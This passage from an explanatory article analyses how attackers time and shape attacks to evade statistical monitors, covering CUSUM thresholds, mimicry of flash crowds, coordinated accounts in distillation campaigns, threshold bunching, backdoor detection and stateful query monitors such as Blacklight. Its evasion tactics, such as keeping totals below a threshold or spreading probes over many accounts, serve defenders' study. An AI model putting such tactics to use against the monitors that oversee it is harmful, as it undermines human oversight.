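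Without a response lag, the jump would earn 4.3 and the slow attack 76.8. *How to detect a salami slicer* (Ekström, Lindensjö and Olofsson, 2020) studies a game of this kind. A thief may or may not be stealing from an account whose balance also fluctuates at random. The account holder sees only the balance and can pay a fixed cost at any time to shut the thief out. The model allows only gradual theft, because a sudden drop would reveal the thief and the holder would stop the theft immediately. In equilibrium, the thief steals at a rate that depends on the holder's current suspicion, and the holder pays once suspicion reaches a threshold. If shutting the thief out is expensive enough, the holder has to randomise when to act.

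Research on industrial control systems also often assumes that defenders can respond quickly. According to *A Comparison of Stealthy Sensor Attacks on Control Systems* (2017), an obvious attack may damage individual components but gives operators a chance to prevent further damage, while the damage from an undetected attack can accumulate and spread. A plant operator may be able to shut a machine down at once, but a payment company that has to collect labels and retrain a model responds more slowly, so jumps are more attractive against it.

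The larger the jump an attacker can manage, the shorter the lag at which jumping beats the best slow attack. At a false-alarm time of 10,000, a jump of 5 standard deviations is better if the lag exceeds about 15 steps. The lag must exceed 35 steps for a jump of 2 and 64 for a jump of 1. The invented fraud example in the previous section had a response lag of 42 hours, so at one step per hour, any jump above about 1.6 standard deviations would beat the best slow attack.

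An operator who raises the threshold to give investigators fewer false alarms makes slow attacks more profitable. Raising the false-alarm time from 10,000 to 1,000,000 steps increases the most a slow attacker can earn tenfold, to 768. The damage from a jump of 5 hardly changes, so the lag would have to exceed 150 steps before the jump earned more.

Responding faster also has a limited effect, because attackers can switch to a slow attack. If the operator in the table halves the lag to 10 steps, an attacker who jumps by 5 earns 54 instead of 104. A rational attacker then switches to the slow attack and earns 77, so the operator saves 27 instead of 50. Reducing the lag further saves almost nothing. To reduce the damage from slow attacks, the operator has to accept more false alarms or find a signal that better separates attacks from ordinary traffic.

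### What if the monitor expects the wrong shift?

The table assumes that operators know the size of the shift and set the monitor's threshold to match. In practice, they have to choose a shift to look for in advance, and the attacker can choose a different one. *Real-Time Detection of Hybrid and Stealthy Cyber-Attacks in Smart Grid* (Kurt, Yılmaz and Wang, 2018) derives when this mismatch defeats CUSUM. The total rises on average only if the attack's distribution is closer, in Kullback–Leibler divergence, to the one the monitor is designed to detect than to the ordinary one. For a change in the mean of normally distributed data, the actual shift must be more than half the expected one. A monitor designed for a shift of 1 will eventually raise an alarm during an attack that shifts the mean by 0.4, but only because noise pushes the total over the threshold.

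We can calculate the loss from a wrong guess for the same Brownian signal, again with a false-alarm time of 10,000 steps and a lag of 20.

| Monitor | Total damage from the best slow attack | Total damage from a jump of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the actual shift | 77 | 104 |
| Always expects a shift of 1 | 290 | 109 |
| Always expects a shift of 0.033 | 77 | 165 |

Against a monitor tuned for a shift of 1, the best slow attack has a shift of about 0.08 and lasts about 3,600 steps. It now earns far more than the jump, which would need a lag of about 57 steps to earn as much. Tuning the monitor for a tiny shift removes this weakness, but the alarm for a jump then takes 13 steps instead of one.

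An operator can run both monitors side by side. To keep the combined false-alarm time at about 10,000 steps, each monitor would need a false-alarm time of about 20,000 steps, and either attack would then earn roughly 110. Xie and colleagues describe a more general version, the mixture approach, which takes a weighted average over all the shifts the operator considers possible. Its detection delay is close to the shortest possible when false alarms are rare. Kurt and colleagues describe a test that requires no assumptions about the attack and measures only how far the data depart from the ordinary distribution. Such tests are usually weaker than CUSUM when the attack matches the shift CUSUM was designed to detect.

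### Dependent data and other kinds of damage

Dependence between observations helps the slow attacker. In a first-order autoregressive model with a correlation of 0.5 between consecutive hours, long averages are √3 times as noisy as with independent data, so an attacker can hide √3 times as much. The best slow attack then earns about 133 instead of 77, even if the operator models the dependence correctly. Dependence makes little difference to a jump, which earns most of its money during the response lag.

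The results also depend on how damage grows with the size of the attack. In their 2026 paper, Ramtin and colleagues let damage per step be proportional to D^ρ, with ρ between 0 and 1. The maximum damage is then of order γ^(1−ρ), and the attacker reaches it when γD is of order 1, as before. Damage proportional to the shift corresponds to ρ = ½ for a change in the mean of normal data. The result does not cover ρ = 1, where damage per step grows with the square of the shift. In the Brownian example, damage before the alarm would then be 2.5 for a shift of 0.033 and 21 for a shift of 5, so the jump would do more damage even if the operator responded instantly. Some attacks work this way, such as a flood of requests, which does much more harm when it slightly exceeds a server's capacity than when it stays slightly below it.

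Proportional damage is a reasonable approximation for stolen cards, but the formulas also assume that only the alarm can end the attack. At one step per hour, the best slow attack takes 97 days, and a gap in a classifier that the operator retrains every night is unlikely to last that long. If the gap closes after 200 hours for unrelated reasons, an attack with a shift of 0.033 can earn at most 6.6. A jump of 5 is over in 21 hours, so the closure doesn't reduce its earnings. Retraining therefore gives attackers a reason to choose larger shifts, even when the operator hasn't detected anything.

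The formulas treat the first alarm as final, so they leave out an advantage of slow attacks. An investigator checking an alarm caused by a tiny shift may find nothing unusual, dismiss it as a false alarm and restart the monitor. The attacker then gets another 2,328 steps on average. A slow attack can also corrupt the monitor's baseline, which the formulas hold fixed.

### More than one attack

An attacker who can find new gaps can jump repeatedly, so the relevant comparison is earnings per step. In the example with a 20-step lag, a jump of 5 earns 104 in 21 steps, while the best slow attack takes more than 2,300 steps to earn 77. Repeated jumps therefore earn more per step if each new gap takes fewer than about 3,100 steps to find. If the operator responds instantly, that limit falls to about 130 steps. A slow attack makes most sense for an attacker who has one gap and is unlikely to find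 another.

Slow attackers also reduce each other's earnings, because the monitor measures their combined shift. One attacker with a shift of 0.033 earns 77 before the alarm. If ten attackers independently choose the same shift, the total shift is 0.33, the alarm comes after 98 steps, and each earns about 3. Unless they coordinate, no attacker can count on staying covert, so jumping before the others do becomes more attractive.

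Kurt and colleagues analyse an attacker who alternates between attacking and pausing, so that CUSUM's total can fall during the pauses. To keep the average total below some level h′, the attacker may attack for at most h′/D steps at a time and must then pause for more than h′/D₀ steps, where D is the divergence from the attack to the ordinary data and D₀ is the divergence in the opposite direction. For a shift of 1 and a target level of 4, this means attacking for up to eight steps and pausing for more than eight. The condition is necessary for avoiding detection but not sufficient, because noise can still push the total over the threshold. The strategy works best against monitors with high thresholds, so operators who want very few false alarms are again more exposed. It also lets an attacker use full-sized payloads while keeping the average shift low.

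None of this requires precise knowledge of the monitor. If the attacker in the Brownian example misjudges γ by a factor of four in either direction, the chosen shift is wrong by a factor of two, and the damage falls by only about 10%. An attacker who knew CUSUM's settings and current total, and could set each observation exactly, could prevent an alarm by keeping the total just below the threshold. *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (2017) points out that even an attacker who knew the settings would need every observation since the monitor started to do this. A fraudster is unlikely to manage it, because other customers' payments also affect the total.

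An attacker can also combine a slow ramp with a jump. *Attacks Against Process Control Systems* (Cárdenas, Amin and colleagues) distinguishes surge attacks, which do as much damage as possible immediately, from bias attacks, which add a small constant error over a long time. The paper's geometric attack starts with tiny deviations and does most of its damage at the end. A fraudster could do the same by sending a few extra payments a day for several weeks and then using the gap at full volume. In the example, 1,000 steps at a shift of 0.033 would earn 33, and a final jump of 5 would add about 100. But an alarm during the slow phase could lead the operator to close the gap before the jump.

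## What distinguishes an engineered break from a natural one?

No method can always tell an engineered break from a natural one by the traffic alone, whether the attacker changes it suddenly or gradually. Suppose a holiday sale and a fraud ring could each bring a card processor 3,000 extra payments of about $80, from the same countries and at the same hours. If every possible record of payments is as likely under one cause as under the other, seeing the record doesn't change the odds between them. Collecting more records of the same kind doesn't help, because those are also equally likely under both causes.

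Few attackers can imitate ordinary traffic that closely, but some come close enough to avoid detection. Yu, Guo and Stojmenovic (2015), in *Fool me if you can*, modelled how people browse popular websites and concluded that bots imitating this behaviour can be impossible to detect. In such cases, an operator needs evidence from outside the monitored traffic, such as a news report, the payment details behind the accounts, or users' responses to a test.

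### Three marks of adversarial drift

Sethi and Kantardzic use "adversarial drift" for changes an attacker makes to evade a classifier. They say it differs from ordinary drift in three ways: only the malicious inputs change, the change depends on which classifier the defender has deployed, and the change lowers that classifier's performance. Their detector, Predict-Detect, builds on these differences, but all three are hard to check in the hours after an alarm.

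The operator has to know which inputs are malicious to find out whether only those have changed, and the labels may take a week to arrive. Malicious inputs can also change even when nobody has studied the classifier. For example, a data breach at a hotel chain may put thousands of new card numbers on the market, and fraud then rises everywhere at once.

A change depends on the deployed classifier if it would not have happened with a different one. Researchers call drift "performative" if a model's own predictions cause it. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) points out that ordinary drift detectors can't separate performative drift from other kinds, and introduces CheckerBoard, the first detector designed to do so. The evaluation included streams that contained both performative and other drift, and three datasets to which the researchers had added performative drift,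 so it is unclear how well the method would work on a live system. Performative drift can also occur without any intent to defraud. A legitimate customer whose $600 payment was declined may try two payments of $300, and many such customers would change the traffic.

Measuring a drop in performance requires labels, and natural changes can cause a drop too. A definition that requires one also excludes some engineered breaks. For example, an attacker might flood a monitor with strange but harmless traffic, hoping that investigators will start to ignore its alarms, and this does not make the classifier less accurate.

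A single input can sometimes be tested for dependence on the classifier. In *Backdoor Attacks During Retraining of Machine Learning Models*, Yudin, Reddy and colleagues studied classifiers for network intrusions and Android malware in which an attacker had planted a backdoor, a hidden pattern that makes the model accept any input containing it. They added increasingly strong random noise to each input and measured how much the model's output changed. Noise should damage the hidden pattern and so reverse the verdict, while the output should change less for an input that is merely unfamiliar and least for a familiar one. In preliminary results, the size of the change was a strong signal for separating the attacker's inputs from natural drift. Existing methods for detecting only drift or only adversarial inputs each missed the other kind. However, an attacker who uses an ordinary gap needs no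 hidden pattern, and noise may also change the verdict on a genuine payment near the decision boundary.

The speed of a break is weak evidence of its cause. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce*, written by staff at the travel site Booking.com, describes fraudsters who gradually send more of whatever has worked and occasionally retry an old attack to see if it still fails. Sudden drift often comes from the company's own software releases, because new code takes effect all at once. But attacks can also be sudden, as with the hailstorm spammers. The paper lists distinguishing platform changes from changes in attack patterns as an open research problem.

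### Is there a known outside cause?

The simplest sign of a natural break is an event that explains it. If the event is a sale, an election or a television programme, the operator can predict when the surge will begin, who will take part and what they will do, then check each prediction against the traffic. Some events recur, so the operator can prepare for them. *Dataset shift quantification for credit card fraud detection* (2019) measures how much the distribution of Belgian card transactions differed between days in the spring of 2015, then groups similar days together. An operator could use such groups to compare a public holiday with earlier days in the same group.

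In May 2017, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) mistook a natural surge in traffic for an attack. The comedian John Oliver had devoted a television episode to net neutrality and given viewers links for filing comments with the commission, whose comment system soon slowed to the point of failure. The next day, the commission's chief information officer blamed a distributed denial-of-service attack, in which many machines send requests to a site in order to overload it. According to the Benton Institute's *Report on Alleged Multiple Distributed Denial-Of-Service Attacks*, the commission's inspector general concluded that no such attack had occurred.

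According to Nextgov's *FCC IG Says the Alleged Net Neutrality DDoS Attack Never Happened* (2018), the surge began minutes after the show ended, and faults in the system's design made the disruption worse. PC Gamer's *The DDoS attacks reported by the FCC last year didn't actually happen* quotes the signs of coordination that the inspector general looked for: identical requests, identical descriptions of the visitors' browser software, and large waves of simultaneous activity. The investigators found none of these, and the FBI had no intelligence about an attack. The correction came 15 months after the event, though the time of the broadcast was public from the start.

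COVID-19 was a much larger natural break. Fraud models compare each payment with the customer's habits, and in the spring of 2020 millions of people changed their habits within weeks. The Atlanta Fed's *Will COVID-19 Exacerbate Ecommerce Fraud?* (2020) warned that such abrupt changes challenge even sophisticated models, especially at the level of individual accounts. Visa described almost all spending during the crisis as "out-of-pattern", which raised the proportion of false positives. In a Bank of England survey, about 35% of banks reported that the pandemic had made their machine-learning models perform worse, according to Finextra's *Bank machine learning models hit hard by Covid*. The survey covered every use of machine learning, not just fraud detection.

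In *Comparative Evaluation of Anomaly Detection Methods for Fraud Detection*, Thimonier, Popineau and colleagues (2023) trained a model on online card payments that a French bank had recorded in 2018, then tested it on other payments from 2018 and on payments from the 2020 dataset. Between the two tests, the model's AUROC fell from 90% to 66% in one country and from 94% to 76% in another. AUROC is the probability that a model scores a random fraudulent payment higher than a random genuine one, and 50% is no better than guessing. An anomaly detector that learned only from genuine payments stayed at about 62% in the first country, below the other model on both test sets.

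Thimonier and colleagues cite the pandemic as a reason for the shift, but it may not explain the whole drop. They merged two independent datasets, one for 2018–2019 and one for 2020–2021, so some of the difference may come from how the data were collected. The model was also two years old, which gave fraudsters time to adapt.

A known cause doesn't rule out an attack. Criminals can launch one during a sale because they expect the operator to blame the sale. A natural event can also change fraud directly. Visa, for example, expected more customers in financial hardship to dispute purchases they had actually made. The operator therefore has to check whether the event explains all of the change. If a merchant's sale accounts for 2,000 extra payments and the processor sees 3,000, the other 1,000 still need an explanation.

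### Flash crowds and floods of machines

In *Flash Crowds and Denial of Service Attacks*, Jung, Krishnamurthy and Rabinovich (2002) compared two flash crowds, which are surges of real visitors to a website, with attacks recorded in seven logs. One crowd came to a website where viewers could play along with a television show, and the other to a site with live results of Chile's 1999 presidential election. Five of the attack logs recorded Code Red, a worm that spread from machine to machine and disabled web servers by sending them a very long request. The other two recorded attempts to crack passwords.

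The table shows the reported differences between engineered and natural breaks. A "network" here is a group of visitors whose internet addresses are close together, such as the customers of one provider.

| | Flash crowds | Code Red |
|---|---|---|
| Networks that had visited the site before | 42.7% and 82.9% | 0%, 0.6%, 1.8% and 14.3% |
| Requests per visitor | Fell below the usual rate | Steady, at three or six a minute |
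| Files requested | Many, with a few very popular | One |

These differences have plausible explanations. People interested in a site tend to come from networks where someone was already interested in it, while an attacker uses whichever machines are vulnerable. Human visitors also wait for a page to load before they click again, so each of them sends fewer requests when the server is slow, whereas an infected machine follows its program regardless of the server's speed.

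This comparison should use networks rather than individual visitors, because only a small share of visitors had been to the site before, even in the flash crowds. A payment company could make a similar comparison with merchants, devices or groups of related accounts. Legitimate traffic can also come mostly from new networks when a service suddenly reaches a new population. If an app becomes popular in a country where it had no users, nearly every network will be new. Jung and colleagues propose dropping requests from unfamiliar networks during an overload, but acknowledge a related bias, since this would hit legitimate visitors from small networks hardest.

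Two flash crowds are a small sample, and some of the attacks were tiny. The site with 0% familiar networks received 28 malicious requests, and the site with 0.6% received 51. Code Red also wasn't designed to look like a crowd. Jung and colleagues thought that imitating one would be difficult, since a site doesn't publish a list of its regular visitors and the attacker would have to send requests from a very large number of networks.

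Later attackers did imitate flash crowds. With enough hijacked machines, each one can request ordinary pages at an ordinary rate, so requests per visitor and file popularity no longer distinguish the attack from a real crowd. *Botz-4-Sale* proposes Kill-Bots, a system that sends visitors a graphical puzzle when the server is overloaded. Some people solve the puzzle, and others give up and leave. Bots that can't solve it keep sending requests, so the system blocks addresses that persist after repeated failures. Once it has blocked them, it stops sending puzzles, which lets in people who couldn't or wouldn't solve them.

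When people and bots produce identical data, the test can still separate them by producing new data in which they behave differently. A payment company does something similar when it asks a customer to confirm a purchase in a banking app. Such tests annoy honest customers, so operators can use them only sparingly. Attackers can also learn to pass them. Machines have solved some graphical puzzles, and an attacker may solve a few by hand, because a flash-crowd attack needs only a low request rate from each bot.

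### Accounts that act in step

Anyone who controls hundreds of accounts has to instruct them, so the accounts tend to send similar inputs at similar times, whereas unrelated customers decide separately. This coordination can be visible even when each input is harmless on its own.

AI companies face this problem with distillation, which is training one model on the outputs of another. The method is common and legitimate, but some providers' terms forbid outsiders from distilling their models. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models in violation of its terms. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

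One example prompt from Anthropic asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full, which any customer might do. The company recognised a campaign when variations of such a prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. In the traffic it attributes to DeepSeek, the accounts also shared payment methods and followed identical patterns with coordinated timing. Anthropic took this as a sign that someone was spreading the work over many accounts to get more done and avoid detection.

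The campaigns also tried to hide their coordination. Moonshot used several types of account, which made them harder to recognise as a group. The developers got some of their access through commercial resellers. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation prompts with requests from unrelated customers. If such a network adds nine ordinary requests for every distillation prompt, a monitor that analyses whole accounts will be analysing traffic that is 90% ordinary.

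Accounts can send the same text or act at the same time for innocent reasons. A company that sells software built on Claude may send the same long instruction on behalf of every customer. Thousands of programs start their daily jobs at midnight, and a class of students may all submit the same exercise within an hour. Shared payment details are better evidence than shared wording, though a business may also pay for many accounts with one card.

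Repeated prompts show that somebody is coordinating the accounts, but not who. Anthropic named the developers based on IP addresses, request metadata, and in some cases reports from other companies that had seen the same behaviour. Some of the metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic says it attributed each campaign with high confidence, but it competes with the companies it accuses, uses the case to argue for export controls on chips, and published no data that outsiders could use to check the attribution.

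### Changes soon after the defender's update

If the operator replaces a classifier without announcing it, honest customers have no reason to change their behaviour, but an attacker whose payments suddenly fail has to look for a new gap. New behaviour that begins shortly after an unannounced update therefore suggests that someone is adapting to the classifier, which is the dependence Sethi and Kantardzic describe.

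The update can also change the data by itself. A new model may give the same payments different scores, and a monitor that tracks scores will then raise an alarm even though customers' behavior hasn't changed. The operator can check for this by running last week's payments through the new model and comparing those scores with this week's. Less obviously, when a company uses several models in sequence, updating one can change the data that reaches the next. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* gives the example of a shop that improves the model on its login page. More fraudsters are then stopped before checkout, so the payment model receives a different mix of customers.

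Companies often release a change to a random subset of users first. If new behaviour appears only among users who face the new classifier, the update probably caused it, because a sale or a pandemic should also affect users who face the old one. The comparison can't show whether the people reacting to the update are criminals or honest customers whose payments it blocked. Attackers who control accounts in both groups can also move their traffic to the group with the weaker classifier, which changes the behaviour seen in both groups.

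Anthropic's report describes one such reaction. When the company released a new Claude model during the MiniMax campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. But Anthropic had announced the release, so honest customers also had a reason to switch, and the report gives no figures for how quickly they did.

Ordinary switching between models is likely to be uneven. People who use a chat application move as soon as the company changes the default model, often without noticing, and developers whose programs always request the newest version move just as quickly. A business that has tested its product with one model may stay with it for months. A large customer that moves half its traffic in a day might be comparing the two models, so the move alone is not suspicious.

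The switch is more informative if many supposedly unrelated accounts make it together. Suppose that 15% of ordinary accounts of a certain size move to a new model on the day of its release. In a group of 200 unrelated accounts of that size, about 30 would move, and chance would rarely push the number above 40. If 95 of the 200 move, something connects them, though it could be a software vendor that changed one setting for all its customers. To use this sign, an operator needs to measure what share of ordinary accounts switched on the day of several earlier releases, separately for each type of customer.

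### Scores just below the threshold

Attackers who adjust an input until the classifier allows it have little reason to adjust it further, so their inputs tend to collect just below the blocking threshold. Economists look for the same pattern when people can influence whether they qualify for a benefit. McCrary (2007), in *Manipulation of the Running Variable in the Regression Discontinuity Design*, gives the example of a waiting room that becomes crowded when patients learn that the doctor plans to give a heart drug to the people in it and a placebo to those in another room.

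McCrary's density test checks for such crowding at a cutoff. It begins with a histogram of very narrow bins, placed so that no bin contains values from both sides of the cutoff. It then fits a smooth curve to the heights of the bins, separately on each side, giving most weight to the bins nearest the cutoff. This yields two estimates of the density at the cutoff, f₊ from above and f₋ from below. The test statistic is based on

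θ = log f₊ − log f₋,

which is zero if the density has no jump. For example, if the curves give 1,000 payments per bin just above a blocking threshold and 1,300 just below it, θ is log(1,000/1,300), or about −0.26. The test then asks if an estimate this far from zero could be due to chance.

McCrary applied the method to elections for the US House of Representatives, where no candidate can control the count precisely, and found no jump at 50%. He found strong evidence of a jump in votes within the House, where members can agree in advance how to vote and see afterwards who kept the agreement. A newer test by Cattaneo, Jansson and Ma needs no histogram and requires choosing one setting instead of two.

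A jump at the threshold can also have innocent explanations. Customers who know that a bank checks transfers of $1,000 may send $990 to save time, and shops often set prices such as $99.99. Some classifiers give many different payments exactly the same score, and that score may lie just below the threshold. These patterns usually existed before the alarm, so an operator should check whether θ is higher after the break than before it.

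The test can also miss manipulation. McCrary describes teachers who can alter the results of an exam that decides who must attend summer school. If they fail some pupils who barely passed and pass an equal number who barely failed, the number on each side stays the same. An attacker could do something similar by sending worthless inputs that score just above the threshold, to fill the gap the real attack left. The jump is also less sharp when attackers can't control their scores precisely. An attacker who can't see the scores may leave a safety margin, and Sethi and Kantardzic's simulated attacker sends averages of allowed inputs, which can lie well inside the allowed region.

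Finding no significant jump doesn't prove that nobody is manipulating the scores. Fitzgerald (2024) ran 45 such tests on data from 36 published studies, and in over 44% of them the data could not rule out a jump of 50%. The problem is worst when there are few observations near the cutoff. If an operator counts 50 payments just above the threshold and 50 just below, a standard 95% confidence interval allows for an excess of up to about 48% below it.

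### Comparing agents who face the same cases

Bunching depends on a sharp threshold, but many systems pay more as a reported value rises, with no cutoff. The American government, for instance, pays health insurers more for patients with more diagnoses, which gives insurers a reason to report illnesses that their patients don't have. An insurer that reports many diagnoses may be cheating, or it may have sicker patients. In *Who's Gaming the System?*, Chang, Warrenburg and colleagues (2024) try to separate the two explanations by causal comparison.

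In their model, an insurer whose patients truly have a diagnosis at rate d* chooses the rate d that it reports so as to maximise

R(d) − λc(d − d*),

where R is the payout, c is the cost of exaggerating, and λ measures how strongly the insurer is deterred from cheating. An observer sees d but not d*, and so can establish only a minimum value for λ. Ranking insurers by that minimum can accuse the wrong one. Chang and colleagues give an example in which R(d) = d and the cost is the square of the exaggeration:

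| | Insurer 1 | Insurer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True rate d* | 5% | 12% |
| Deterrence λ | 10 | 30 |
| Reported rate d | 10% | 13.7% |
| Minimum λ that an observer can establish | 5 | 3.66 |

Insurer 1 doubles its true rate and insurer 2 raises its own by less than two points, yet insurer 2 looks worse on both reported rate and minimum λ.

Chang and colleagues address this by estimating what each insurer would have reported for the same patients. They train a model to predict a diagnosis from a patient's characteristics and insurer, then change only the insurer. If insurer 1 would have reported more diagnoses than insurer 2 for those patients, insurer 1 has the lower λ. They prove that this comparison ranks all insurers correctly under their assumptions, although the size of each λ remains unknown.

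In simulated data with 20 agents, auditing the seven that the best causal method ranked as most suspicious found 86% of the five worst offenders, compared with 52% for an anomaly detector. The agents in this test handled very different kinds of cases. When the cases were similar, the causal method had no advantage. Ranking agents by payout alone was worse than picking them at random when the agents most prone to cheating had the healthiest patients.

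The evidence from real data is much weaker. Chang and colleagues ranked US states by how readily their healthcare providers diagnosed diabetes in patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, and compared the ranking with 104 statistics. States with more for-profit providers tended to rank as more prone to gaming, which fits earlier suspicions. But the highest correlation was only 0.29, and chance alone would be expected to produce three or four at least that strong.

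A card processor could use the method to compare merchants that serve similar customers. If the fraud model suddenly scores one merchant's payments as safer than it would score the same customers' payments at other shops, an investigator has a reason to look at that merchant. The method needs enough data on each agent, so it suits merchants better than accounts that a fraudster uses for a day. It also assumes that the processor can observe every relevant difference between the customers, and that gaming explains any remaining difference. An honest merchant with an unusual business violates the second assumption. Chang and colleagues warn against unfounded accusations and suggest running the method alongside existing audits for a time, without acting on its results.

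### How much can several signs prove?

Every sign described so far also appears in some natural breaks, so the chance that a break with the sign is engineered depends on how common each kind of break is. Suppose a processor has 2 engineered and 20 natural breaks a year. Without other evidence, the chance that a given break is engineered is 2 in 22, or 9%. Suppose also that accounts act in step in 80% of engineered breaks and 10% of natural ones. In an average year, 1.6 engineered breaks and 2 natural ones show this sign. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a break with the sign is engineered is 1.6/3.6, or 44%.

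A sign that appears eight times as often in attacks as in natural breaks therefore still leaves a natural cause slightly more likely. A second sign with the same rates, such as new bunching below the threshold, helps a lot if it is independent of the first within each kind of break. The table shows what the operator should then expect.

| Signs seen | Engineered breaks a year | Natural breaks a year | Chance that the break is engineered |
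|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1.28 | 0.2 | 86% |
| Exactly one | 0.64 | 3.6 | 15% |
| Neither | 0.08 | 16.2 | 0.5% |

The two signs may not be independent, because a single software vendor can make thousands of accounts send the same prompt and move them to a new model on the same day. If half of the natural breaks that show one sign also show the other, instead of a tenth, then one natural break a year shows both, and the chance that a break with both signs is engineered falls from 86% to 56%. Signs from separate sources, such as payment details and a test sent to the users, are less likely to share an innocent cause.

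The rates also change if attackers know which signs the operator uses. Suppose they suppress both signs, so that each appears in only 10% of engineered breaks, the same rate as in natural ones. The chance that a break is engineered is then 9% whatever the operator sees, the same as before checking for the signs. Most engineered breaks now show neither sign, so an operator who still trusts the old table will put the chance that such a break is engineered at 0.5% and close the case.

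Hiding the signs of an engineered break makes an attack harder or less profitable. To keep accounts from acting in step, the attacker has to give them different prompts, schedules and payment cards. An attacker who waits a few weeks after an update loses the income from those weeks, and the next update may close the gap first. Staying far below the threshold rules out some of the most profitable payments, and an attacker who avoids early signs such as probing knows less about what will pass. The most useful signs are therefore those that an attacker can hide only by earning less. Fraudsters can't stop cardholders from eventually disputing the payments, but by then the attack may be weeks old.

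## Can a monitor catch the probing before the jump?

A jump does most of its damage while the operator is still preparing a countermeasure, so an alarm during the probing is more useful than a quick alarm after the jump. In the invented fraud example, the response lag was 42 hours, so an operator who noticed the probing 42 hours before the jump could have the new classifier running when the jump began.

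A single probe is hard to recognise because a test payment of $60 looks like any other payment of $60. But to locate a decision boundary, an attacker has to send many slightly different inputs and compare the results, and that series is easier to recognise. A stateful monitor stores earlier inputs and evaluates each new one together with them, so it can detect the series even when each input looks ordinary on its own.

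Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers, where the attacker wants an adversarial example, an image changed so slightly that people still see a dog but the classifier labels it a cat. Attackers who can see only the classifier's outputs usually need hundreds to tens of thousands of queries to make one, and most of them are small variations on earlier queries.

### How a stateful monitor works

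Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, describe the parts that these monitors have in common. A card processor could put them together as follows:

1. The monitor extracts features from each new payment, turning it into a short list of numbers such as the amount, the hour and the type of merchant.
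2. It looks up the features of earlier payments in a store.
3. It measures how similar the new payment is to the closest ones in the store.
4. It flags the payment if the similarity passes a threshold.
5. The processor acts on the flag, for example by declining the payment or closing the account.

Whether a monitor can catch the probing depends heavily on the features it compares. If they record too much detail, an attacker can make the next probe look new by changing something irrelevant, but if they record too little, unrelated customers will look alike. Legitimate activity also repeats more often in payments than in images. A commuter may buy the same coffee at the same shop every morning, whereas two unrelated photographs almost never match.

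### A separate store for each account

*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) introduced the first monitor of this type for adversarial examples. It keeps a separate store for each account. A neural network turns each image into 256 numbers, and is trained to give nearly the same numbers for a rotated or brightened copy. For each new image, the monitor finds the 50 most similar earlier images from the same account and averages their distances from the new one. If the average is below a threshold, the operator cancels the account and clears the account's store. The researchers set the threshold so that the monitor would flag 0.1% of ordinary images.

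An attacker loses an account with each flag, so Chen and colleagues measured how many accounts an attacker would lose while making one adversarial example. They also tested attackers who knew about the monitor and disguised their queries. The last column below gives the number of queries per account.

| Attack | Success rate | Queries | Accounts lost | Queries per account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating the classifier's gradient | 100% | 325,200 | 6,377 | 51 |
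| Following the decision boundary | 100% | 14,720 | 288 | 51 |
| Estimating the gradient with disguised queries | 76% | 13,400 | 97 | 138 |
| Training a local copy of the classifier | 14% | 8,192 | 82 | 100 |

The monitor needs 50 stored images for its comparison, so it can't flag an account before the 51st query. It repeatedly caught the two undisguised attacks on that query. The disguise let each account last more than twice as long. The disguise worked much better against a monitor that compared images pixel by pixel, which flagged the disguised attack only 12 times.

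The undisguised attacks still succeeded every time, because the experiment allowed the attacker to continue from a new account. The monitor therefore makes an attack require more accounts but doesn't prevent it. Getting 97 accounts may be difficult if the service requires a separate credit card or phone number for each one. But the distillation campaigns that Anthropic reported used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, enough for almost 250 attacks of this kind.

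An attacker with only one account could wait for the store to empty. If the store keeps each query for 100 hours, avoiding 97 flags this way takes more than a year. If it keeps the last 10,000 queries, the attacker can push out the old ones with random images. Chen and colleagues estimate that this would raise the price of one adversarial example from $20 to about $1,500 at the rates of a commercial image service. Both estimates assume the attacker knows which query would cause the next flag.

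### One store for all accounts

*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) describes a monitor that removes the advantage of having many accounts by comparing each query with everyone's earlier queries. That requires a very fast comparison. The monitor first sorts the image's colour values into coarse bins, so that tiny changes disappear. It then slides a window of 20 values along the image, one value at a time, and converts each window into a hash, a number that changes unpredictably when anything in the window changes. A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values and produces 3,053 hashes.

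Blacklight keeps the 50 highest of an image's 3,053 hashes as its fingerprint, and flags a new image if its fingerprint shares more than 25 hashes with any stored fingerprint. Changing one colour value affects at most 20 of the 3,053 hashes, which on average alters less than one hash in the fingerprint. Every hash includes a secret random number, so outsiders can't work out which parts of an image determine its fingerprint. The operator rejects each flagged query but leaves the account open, and deletes the stored fingerprints every day or two.

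In tests with five attacks on four image classifiers, Blacklight detected every attack before it succeeded, usually after two to seven queries, although one slow attack took up to 48. It flagged fewer than 0.1% of ordinary images. When the operator rejected all flagged queries, no attacker succeeded within 100,000 attempts.

Li and colleagues ran the same attacks against the monitor with separate stores and assumed that the attacker would continue from another account after each ban. It flagged fewer than 2% of the attack queries, and between 78% and 100% of the attacks succeeded. Most of the difference follows from the design. The monitor clears its store after every flag and then waits for 50 more images, so it can flag at most one query in 51, or 1.96%. It relies on the ban to stop the attack, but in this test the attacker could switch accounts.

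A shared store produces more accidental matches because it makes more comparisons. Suppose two unrelated queries match once in a billion comparisons, and 1,000 accounts each send 1,000 queries a day. Separate stores make about 500 million comparisons a day, which gives one false match every two days. A shared store makes about 500 billion, which gives 500 false matches a day. Popular content adds more, because when thousands of people forward the same joke on a messaging platform, a shared store contains thousands of copies, while most separate stores would contain only one. However, a false flag does less harm under Blacklight's rules, since the user loses one query instead of an account.

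The 0.1% figure also came from unrelated images. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) tested Blacklight on 100 sequences of camera stills whose background hardly changes. With its recommended settings, Blacklight flagged all 100 as attacks in one test and 96 in another. Different settings removed these false alarms, but Blacklight then missed about half of the real attacks.

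### Attackers who send few probes or none

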